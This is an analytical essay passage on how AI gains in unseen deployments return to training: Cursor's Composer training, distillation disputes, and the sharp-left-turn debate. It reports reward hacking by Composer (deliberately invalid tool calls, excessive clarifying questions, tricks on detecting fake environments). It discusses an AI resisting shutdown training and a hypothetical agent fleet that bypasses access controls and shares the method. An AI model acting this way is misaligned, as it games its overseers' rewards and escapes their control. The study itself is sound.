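The model in the first four versions would stay the same all year, even if the company upgraded its everyday agent. Each saved file would carry a record of where it came from, so the researchers could tell accumulation from spread. People would have to check the files for answers to the test tasks, and the tasks would have to change every month so agents could not learn them.

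The study would be large enough to detect a modest average gain. With 100 tasks, the difference between two versions at one company has a standard error of at most about 7 points. If the true gain also varies between companies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is

√(7² + 10²) ÷ √40 ≈ 1.9 points,

so an average gain of 5 points would stand out clearly. Showing that gains compound would be harder, because the researchers would have to compare one month's gain with the next, and those differences might be only a point or two. They would probably need more companies or more tasks.

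An average could also hide the cases that matter most. If one agent in 40 became far more capable while the rest did not improve, the average might rise by only a point, so the researchers should publish every company's curve. Companies that volunteer may have unusually good records or unusually little to hide, and the study would provide little evidence about people who run open-weight models in secret. Its tests would also detect only the abilities that someone had thought to include.

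## Other ways unseen use reaches training

Training can shape an ability even if the developer receives no transcripts from the people who use it. To teach a model to reconcile invoices, a developer could use made-up invoices, its own accounts, or records from the few wholesalers willing to share theirs. So a developer that can't see half of all use doesn't necessarily lose half of what that use could teach. But only some of these substitutes change the weights directly, and all of them work best for tasks the developer already knows about.

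### Simulated tasks and users

Programming is especially easy to simulate. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Composer 2, the coding model in its editor, on practice tasks in virtual machines set up like a programmer's computer, with the same tools as the real product. The model attempted each task several times, and training made the better attempts more likely.

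Repeated attempts supply a reward R and an average b to compare it with, both of which developer A lacked in the wholesaler's case. Suppose the model tries a task 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so the update weights each success by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. A real user normally asks only once. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Cursor's training system, says that a bad attempt annoys a customer in real use but wastes only computing time in simulation.

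Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for the model it started from. On the public Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of additional code, so simulation accounts for only part of these gains.

Simulation can also teach a model to keep notes. When a long task fills its context window, Composer 2 summarises its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favours summaries that lead to success. A model trained this way may keep better notes in a private deployment that its developer never sees. However, the training covers only notes within a single task, not those an agent builds up over months at one company.

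People are harder to simulate than computers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that modelling the user is the hardest part of building simulated training environments. A second model can play the user, but it will not behave exactly like a real person. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

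The larger problem for unseen use is that somebody has to think of the task. A developer can simulate a supplier that counts in pallets only if it knows or guesses that such mix-ups happen. Cursor chose its practice tasks to reflect the most common uses of its editor, so unusual ones probably got little attention. Cursor could also draw on GitHub, where a model can download a public project and install the software it depends on to get a working environment, but wholesalers don't publish their delivery records in the same way.

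### Staff as a sample

A developer can watch its own employees more closely than its customers. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions. One task starts with a short complaint that a job reports failure after three attempts, even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with logs full of misleading warnings. The fault is in a separate tool that converts the code to an older form.

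Real requests like this one are vaguer than those in public benchmarks and require larger code changes. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10.

CursorBench is a test, so it affects the weights only indirectly, by helping Cursor decide which version to release. A company could also train on staff sessions, but those sessions would still come from a narrow group. Cursor's engineers would probably notice a new programming ability early, but they would notice one in purchasing or tax law late, if at all. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code sessions have a milder form of this problem because they include customers as well as staff, but they still cover mostly programming.

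The staff sample does change over time. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first, and engineers now also give agents jobs such as monitoring experiments. These changes help Cursor keep up with other users only if those users' work is changing in similar ways.

### Shared sessions and the limits of reweighting

Business customers can opt in to training, and a developer could offer them discounts or free use in return. Shared sessions may be the best substitute because they can include outcomes. If the wholesaler shared all 2,000 requests and its month-end figures, a developer could use them to update the weights, build a test or compile statistics. But the customers with the most sensitive work are the least able to share it. For example, a bank that isn't allowed to let Anthropic's reviewers read certain files can't share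 those files in return for a discount.

Developers can partly correct for this by reweighting, as they can with consumer opt-outs. This invented example assumes that customers have shared 100 sessions and that the developer knows the mix of task types in 1,000 unseen ones.

| Task | Shared sessions | Success rate in shared sessions | Unseen sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80 | 90% | 300 |
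| Reading documents | 20 | 60% | 500 |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 0 | Unknown | 200 |

The shared sessions have an average success rate of 84%. To represent the unseen ones, each shared programming session needs a weight of 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75, and each document session a weight of 500 ÷ 20 = 25. The estimate for those 800 unseen sessions is then

(300 × 0.90 + 500 × 0.60) ÷ 800 ≈ 71%.

The weight for negotiation would be 200 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The true success rate in negotiation sessions could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rate for all 1,000 unseen sessions could be anywhere from 57% to 77%. More shared programming sessions would not narrow this range.

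Training has the same limit, because a developer can multiply the updates from document sessions by 25 but has no negotiation sessions to multiply. Even where the two groups overlap, large weights make the result unreliable. With only 20 document sessions, the 60% estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. The shared document sessions must also resemble the unseen ones.

### Clio's summaries

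The developer in that example needed to know the number of unseen sessions of each type. For use that passes through its own systems, Anthropic can estimate this with Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes the main steps. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. A model then grades the summary of each remaining cluster from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

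Clio produces only statistics. Anthropic might learn from a cluster summary that many people want help matching invoices to deliveries, but it would still have to write practice tasks before this could affect the weights. The summary also wouldn't show whether the invoices matched in the end. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing likewise passes on conclusions without the underlying text, but only about possible misuse.

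Clio drops small groups, which hides rare uses, as in Anthropic's study of agents. It also can't count chats that Anthropic never processes, such as those on private machines. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), warns that personal details could get through if several privacy safeguards failed together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

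### Code, skills and posts on the public web

People publish some of what they make with AI, and developers train on public text and code. An agent on a laptop might fix a bug in an open-source project, and the fix could then enter the training data of several companies, including some whose models the laptop's owner has never used.

There is good evidence that public fixes end up in models' weights. According to Cursor's report, OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce from memory some of the public fixes behind it. Remembering a fix is not the same as being better at fixing bugs, but Cursor did find that learning from code helps in later training. It trained a smaller Qwen model on three amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code earned higher rewards.

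Public traces leave out most of the process. A project's history usually contains the final fix but not the prompts, the failed attempts or the user's complaints. Skills are more informative because people write them down as lessons, and future models could learn a lot from the roughly 2 million public ones. But companies have an obvious reason to keep their best ones private. A published skill also can't affect any model's weights until a developer collects it and trains on it.

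### How Cursor trains on live use

Transcripts that never return to the developer may still train another company's model. Cursor's "real-time RL" is an unusually well-documented case. The company first used it for Tab, its small autocomplete model, and then for Composer.

In each cycle, Cursor's editor first records how people respond to the current version of Composer, for example whether they keep its edits or send an unhappy reply. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version, or checkpoint, through its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

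Speed matters because feedback is most useful for training the model version that received it. If the model has changed a lot since then, the rewards apply to behaviour it may no longer show, and training is more likely to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

Cursor tested the method in an A/B test on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
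|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margin of error. The first measure is still better evidence of competence than a thumbs-up, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, though bad code can survive if nobody checks it. The improvements are also modest. Dzhulgakov compares live training to the cherry on top of a cake, and Cassano points out that it can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one long enough to provide feedback.

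The model also found two ways to cheat. One was to make invalid tool calls deliberately on hard tasks. Composer acts by calling tools, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, which had the same effect as a reward of 0. If the model could expect a reward of −0.5 on a task it was likely to fail, it did better by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

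Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, a trick that was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalize asking too much, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

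Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with live users than in simulation, because a person who wants working code won't be satisfied with a high score. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the reward reflects the user's annoyance. GPT-4o's users had rewarded flattery, and Composer's users did not stop it from asking too many questions, so Cursor's staff had to step in.

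Cursor currently gets a reaction within about an hour, but as tasks get longer, people may return to a background agent only every few hours. Cursor expects this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If it succeeds, an organisation's sessions could improve a model that only that organisation uses, while the developer of the underlying model sees none of them.

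### The Kimi model under Composer 2

Composer 2 has such an underlying model. Cursor's technical report confirms that it started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Cursor did not mention this when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

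Moonshot didn't object. Willison (2026) quotes its statement congratulating Cursor and describing the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, estimated that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own work. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that it started from the same Kimi weights and that Cursor's own work accounted for 85% of the computing.

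Two companies trained Composer 2's weights, so it is hard to say who its developer is. None of these accounts mention users' transcripts going back to Moonshot. For Moonshot, a Composer session is outside the training loop, although it can change a descendant of Moonshot's model within hours. Users can keep their code out of training by turning on Cursor's privacy mode.

Cursor built its product on other developers' models, and it now belongs to one of their competitors. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX, which also trains the Grok models, had completed its acquisition of the company. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, had reported in July on a joint model. In its announcement, Cursor promises more computing power and cheaper models but does not discuss how Grok will use Cursor's data.

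### Training on a rival's outputs

A transcript can also train a competitor's model through distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The three had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in February. OpenAI had also warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek, according to Computer Weekly.

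The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger. It accuses seven Chinese companies, and gives these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
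| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The companies wrote many of the prompts to draw out particular abilities, but some exchanges came from ordinary use. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so people there often use it through resellers. According to Anthropic, some resellers save the conversations and sell them, and SenseTime trained on such transcripts. A programmer's session can therefore end up in SenseTime's training data even if Anthropic's terms keep it out of Claude's.

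Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot, it says, passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, people who believed they were using Kimi had their text processed by Anthropic, a company they had not chosen. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude without showing them the answers. Anthropic thinks these practices probably break privacy laws and the companies' own terms. The policies described earlier, such as Moonshot's promise not to train on API requests, therefore protect users only if the companies follow them.

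In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the activity to people at Moonshot.

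These accusers are not fully independent of one another, because Anthropic shares its findings with other developers and the authorities. Still, Anthropic can see the requests to its own model, and its account gives specific dates, volumes and methods. That account is strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place, and somewhat weaker evidence about who ordered it.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. In July, a spokesperson said the claims lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, CSET translation). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run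 *Global Times*).

The ministry is right that US companies do this too. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, fine-tuned its Inkling model on outputs from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and stolen payment details, so the dispute is mostly about permission. People also disagree about how much distillation contributes. Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that concerns are largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a small part can be enough, since its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

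### Who is responsible for alignment

When Cursor trains on live use, it chooses the rewards, sees the transcripts and decides which version to release. Moonshot does none of this, and can't test a Composer checkpoint before it reaches users. Cursor is therefore in the best position to keep Composer aligned, that is, acting as its users and developers intend.

Cursor does some of this work. It rewards good coding style and clear communication, and penalises habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also tests how the model handles unclear requests and interruptions. When staff noticed during training that the model was writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, they added rewards to discourage this. These checks mostly cover how well the model works as a programming assistant, so a model that behaved well in all of them could still mislead users about something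 Cursor didn't measure.

Frequent releases make gradual changes harder to notice. Cursor could release a checkpoint every five hours, or 144 in a month. If each lowered a safety score by 0.05 points, no single drop would stand out from the noise, but together they would lower the score by 7.2 points. Cursor would need to compare new checkpoints with a much older one as well as the previous one.

Moonshot is still partly responsible for faults that were already in the Kimi weights. Further training may not remove them, and Cursor may not have looked for them. The tests Cursor used to choose a base model covered coding knowledge, how well the model predicted Cursor's own code, and how well it tracked a program's state.

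Distillation divides responsibility differently because the original developer has not agreed to it. Anthropic says the safeguards that limit misuse of Claude do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Its experiments also suggest that such a model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. Whoever trains the new model has to build safeguards for it. Anthropic can only make the copying harder, and that may just shift it to other models. Anthropic reports that when Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way, Z.AI's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

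## Whether missing feedback supports the analogy with human evolution

The dispute about capability growth goes back to an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped early humans for life in prehistoric Africa, and their descendants reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. Some AI researchers expect AI capabilities to jump in a similar way, while others think the comparison is a mistake. Neither of the two essays at the centre of the dispute discusses whether developers receive transcripts, so it is unclear which side missing transcripts support.

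### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that an AI will at some point start to work very well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would become capable enough to threaten the world more or less alone. He calls this the sharp left turn, and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

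The main evidence is what happened to humans. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. But it gave people hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to maximise fitness. Those desires led to plenty of descendants as long as people had few other options. People later invented contraception and used it. Their abilities carried over to the modern world much better than the link between their behaviour and their fitness.

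Soares also argues that we should expect the same from AI, because many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its developers want. A system that reasons better may also realise that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, and training it to accept shutdown may then stop working.

This argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains. It also does not depend on missing transcripts. Soares expects models to do better and better on measures of alignment before the jump, which could give even a developer with every transcript a false sense of security.

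### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that is absent from AI development. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes. Human culture let each generation keep part of what the previous one had learned.

Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

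2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in the time that natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, that still leaves

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000,

so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The guess about how much survives hardly matters, because it would have to fall to one part in 126 million before culture's advantage shrank to tenfold. The weaker assumption is that one brain update is worth about as much as one round of selection across a whole species. Pope thinks it is probably worth more.

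AI developers do not train millions of small learners and then delete them. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, so Pope sees no billion-fold reserve for an AI to release. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately build an inner learning process whose objective does not mention human values;
2. give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that produced it;
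3. let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

In the human case, the inner process is learning in the brain and the outer one is natural selection.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they deliberately gather new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than people do. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, and expects alignment methods to keep working. The essay lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. The advance most like an agent with saved notes is RETRO, which lets a model look up stored text. Pope expects that alignment methods would need some retuning to work with RETRO, but would not require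 starting over.

### The argument in four premises

Pope's essay is mainly about how developers use computing power in training. The claim that training will shape every large capability gain goes further, because it also covers what happens after release. It needs four premises:

1. The human jump came from learning within people's lifetimes, and natural selection did not shape what they learned.
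2. An AI's ability to learn from its context and tools is itself a product of training.
3. Training covers the ways people use AI closely enough to shape what this ability produces.
4. Gains made in use return to training before they accumulate very far.

Use that developers cannot observe or train on, which is probably more than half of all use, weakens the last two premises. Training covers less of what people do, and many gains from use have no direct way back into training. The second premise still holds, because developers can teach a model to use tools and take notes by training it on simulated tasks before release.

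However, the second premise is less reassuring than it seems, because natural selection also shaped the human ability to learn, and people used that ability for things selection had never favoured. Developers do have finer control, since they can reward a useful note or a single step of reasoning, whereas selection could act only on survival and reproduction. But this control extends only to the kinds of learning that come up in training, so the argument still depends on how much of the learning that happens in use also comes up in training.

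### How well anyone understands the human jump

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already pass on some of what they learn. Their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it, which should allow a great deal of copying. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they still passed on so much less than would have benefited them.

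Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a second evolutionary process, which took off once each person who learned an idea passed it on to more than one other person on average. Near that threshold, a slight improvement in copying could have had an enormous effect. Suppose 1,000 people know a technique. If each learner passes it on to 0.9 others on average, about 5 people learn it in the fiftieth round of copying, compared with about 117,000 if the average is 1.1.

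The jump might also have depended on a lucky discovery. Kulveit imagines a world where any ancestor who repeats a certain string of 128 bits gains a magical advantage. Everyone can easily pass on 128 bits, but nobody has found the right ones. Real history may or may not have been like this, and Kulveit concludes that a sudden jump in AI can't be ruled out.

A reader replied that the animal channels are far weaker than speech. Young beavers do not learn from a dam how to build a better one, and imitation conveys a movement without the reason for it. Pope would then need to correct his claim only slightly, to say that animals pass on some learning but do not keep improving it. This seems right about animals, but it leaves open what started the improvement in humans, which was Kulveit's main point. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Kulveit goes further and argues that cultural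 evolution running on AI systems is an existential risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, challenged Pope's inference in an exchange titled *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that it would be reassuring about AI if humans had developed gradually over millions of years and consciously tried to maximise their fitness, so what actually happened should count as some evidence in the other direction. Pope replied that an event supports a theory only if the theory makes the event more likely, and that human history made the jump almost certain whether or not learning systems generally tend to make such jumps.

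Suppose someone initially gives this general tendency a probability of 20%, and thinks it would have made the human jump certain. If the jump was equally certain without it, the probability stays at 20%. If the jump was only 50% likely without it, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

To conclude that evolution provides no evidence, Pope would therefore have to be nearly certain about what caused the human jump, and Kulveit's objections make that certainty hard to justify. It would be fairer to say that evolution provides weak evidence. Mowshowitz accepts that if the jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing evolution.

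Mowshowitz also questions Pope's three conditions. He argues that it shouldn't matter whether anyone builds the inner process deliberately, and that the process might not need billions of times more power if it is better at what matters. Supervision could also exist but be too weak. Reproduction still limits culture, since monastic communities without children tend to stay small, but it did so more effectively when culture changed slowly.

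Pope replied that the conditions describe only a jump with the same causes as the human one, and were never a list of everything that could go wrong. This answers the criticism, but it also means that an AI system that met none of the conditions could still make a large gain that training never shaped, if the gain had some other cause.

### Learning with fixed weights

One commenter on Pope's essay objected that AI systems would gain many abilities without gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. The commenter gave the example of Auto-GPT, an early program for running language models as agents. Its public code had hundreds of open issues and proposed changes, and people could improve it without retraining its models.

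Pope replied that the essay was meant to cover such cases. Training gives a model the ability to help improve Auto-GPT, but Pope denied that this ability would cause a sharp left turn, even if it added capabilities faster than training could. Pope argued that it would not release anything like the reserve of learning that culture released in humans. The commenter answered that Soares was describing a level of capability at which a system can reflect, deceive and have original insights, and that how the system reached that level did not matter.

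Laboratory experiments with notes and scaffolds have since confirmed that systems can improve a lot without gradient descent, though the gains are far smaller than the jump humans made. This does not refute a claim about what happens above a threshold, because systems may not have reached it yet.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests what that threshold might be. He says open-ended progress needs new ideas and a way to select the good ones and keep building on them. He thinks Pope focuses on how people pass on ideas and neglects selection and accumulation. Mathematicians, for example, built their field without computer proof checkers because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and their judgment improved with practice. In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, mainly because what they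 selected did not accumulate beyond the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

Byrnes also wrote then that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. That is out of date, because AI has since solved some well-known open problems in mathematics. These results weaken any argument that AI can't produce and recognise good new ideas. They are less relevant to accumulation, because proving a theorem doesn't change a model's weights.

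In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights. The example is a model trained on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because the concepts depend on one another and the model has to make sense of the unfamiliar text again for every token it writes. A human student could learn to answer such questions in weeks or months because studying changes her brain. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would not help much, because they would be just one more textbook.

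A commenter replied that a model can write down a partial explanation and build on it, so it doesn't have to understand everything in one pass, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but the commenter agreed that current models would fail it. The commenter doubted, however, that automating AI research would require so many new concepts, since models already know the field's existing ones.

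If Byrnes is right, privately deployed models with fixed weights can't get very far beyond what they learned in training, however many transcripts developers can't see. His view is reassuring about agents that only keep notes, but worrying about future systems that learn by changing their own weights.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) expects more from notes. It predicts that models will keep getting better at using saved memories, especially if developers train them to. That would fit the premise that learning ability is trained, but it would also let models accumulate more learning in private deployments. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that reinforcement learning would eventually produce continual learning if high rewards required it, but that this training is expensive and there are too few open-ended environments with rewards that models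 can't cheat.

The line between notes and weights may also become less clear. In February 2026 Sakana AI described Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network turns a document directly into a small set of extra weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. If the operator of an open-weight model could use such methods privately, they would be adding new knowledge to the weights without the original developer's involvement.

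### What developers miss in unseen use

The same weights usually run in both seen and unseen use, so developers have a good chance of encountering any ability that comes from the weights alone. Suppose an ability appears in one session in a million, and the developer can examine a random 10 million sessions. That sample should contain about ten examples, with about a 0.005% chance of containing none. Recognising the ability would be harder than recording it, but being unable to see half of all sessions would make little difference.

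This reasoning fails for abilities that depend on saved files. If an agent becomes unusually capable by drawing on a year of notes at one company, a fresh copy of the model won't be as capable, and the developer could examine a billion sessions elsewhere without finding the ability. Missing transcripts therefore matter most for gains that build up over a long time.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who gives humans their brains and basic drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Ev returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the drives Ev gave them, but their inventions have changed what those drives lead to. Byrnes considers real-time supervision a major difference between Ev and AI developers, who can check on their systems much more often.

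The developer of an open-weight model is closer to Ev's position than Byrnes's comparison suggests, because it cannot observe private copies or intervene in them. But the customers running those copies can. If a wholesaler's agent starts handling invoices strangely, the wholesaler can read its notes, delete them or turn the agent off. Early humans had no such supervisor. Customers mostly check whether the work gets done, though, and may not notice when an agent does it well by unacceptable means.

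Isolation also limits how far gains accumulate. If a thousand companies keep their agents' notes private, each has to discover the same methods again, much as animals without culture do. Shared libraries remove this obstacle, and if useful skills reach more than one new deployment on average, they could spread in the way Kulveit describes. But developers can also read public libraries, so sharing often makes gains easier to see as well as faster. A large private pool of agents would speed up gains in the same way, but developers would not be able to see them.

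The fourth premise also seems to imply that returning gains to training is good, which is not always true. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o suggests that training on users' approval can make a model worse. Pope compares two routes to fast progress and considers the one in which AIs keep refining their own training data riskier, because strange feedback loops could lead them away from human values. A developer without access to private use loses a chance to correct problems there, but also avoids training on any bad habits that private users would reward.

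### A sealed fleet of agents

Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 agents for a year on an open-weight model, using its own servers with no outside connection. Each agent completes 50 tasks a day and adds lessons to a shared memory, so the fleet completes about 18 million tasks. The model's weights never change. These figures are invented.

The fleet resembles the beginning of human culture in an important way, because its shared memory preserves some of what each agent learns and every agent can build on it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that current models have no pathway from context to weights. What an agent learns in a session therefore normally disappears when the session ends, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies.

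The scale is very different, however. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and each agent processes 10 million tokens a day, which makes 3.65 trillion for the fleet in a year. Training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as use does, so the fleet uses

3.65 ÷ (3 × 15) ≈ 8%

as much computing as training did. It would have to run for about 12 billion years to use a billion times as much.

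The fleet looks more like human evolution if we count updates. Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer process, and the fleet might revise its memory 50,000 times a day while the weights stay fixed. But each note in that memory adds little to what the model already knows, whereas a newborn human has to learn nearly everything.

| Pope's condition | Does the fleet meet it? |
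|---|---|
| A deliberately built inner learning process with no human values in its objective | Partly. The company builds the memory system on purpose and may keep whatever raises the success rate, but a model trained on human text and preferences writes the notes. |
| Billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process | No. The fleet uses about 8% as much computing as training did. |
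| No supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process | Yes, as far as the developer is concerned. The company can still inspect the memory and delete it. |

How much the fleet improves depends on how well it can tell good lessons from bad ones. Suppose the agents propose 100 changes to the memory, of which 20 would help and 80 would each do as much harm as a good change does good. A checker that accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones adds 18 good and 8 bad. If it accepts 30% of the bad ones instead, it adds 24 bad changes to the same 18 good ones, and the memory gets worse.

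Pope makes the same point about autonomous learning in general. A system can keep improving as long as it can tell its better outputs from its worse, but in most fields its scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Chess and mathematical proofs are exceptions because they have reliable checks. Mowshowitz adds that a system optimised against a flawed judge will inherit the judge's flaws, and that repeated rounds would probably amplify them. The manufacturer's agents would therefore probably improve most at jobs with quick, clear results, such as keeping machines running, and least at jobs such as negotiating long contracts.

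The alignment problem could be harder to notice than the gain in ability. Suppose some agents discover that they finish tasks faster by getting around the company's access controls, and they record the method in the shared memory. The success rate rises and the staff are pleased. Someone would have to read the right notes or check the access logs to find the problem, and the developer could do neither. This could happen even if the fleet did not use billions of times more computation than training.

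This fleet seems more likely to make fast progress by one of Pope's routes than to repeat the human jump. If the agents could run experiments in the factory, they would gather manufacturing data that no developer has. Pope expects the need for new data to limit how far such a system can go in a new field. Byrnes thinks this underrates judgment, because some researchers learn much more than others from the same number of experiments, and published papers already contain a lot of useful data that has been poorly analysed. On Byrnes's view, the amount of data the fleet collected would be a poor guide to how much it had learned.
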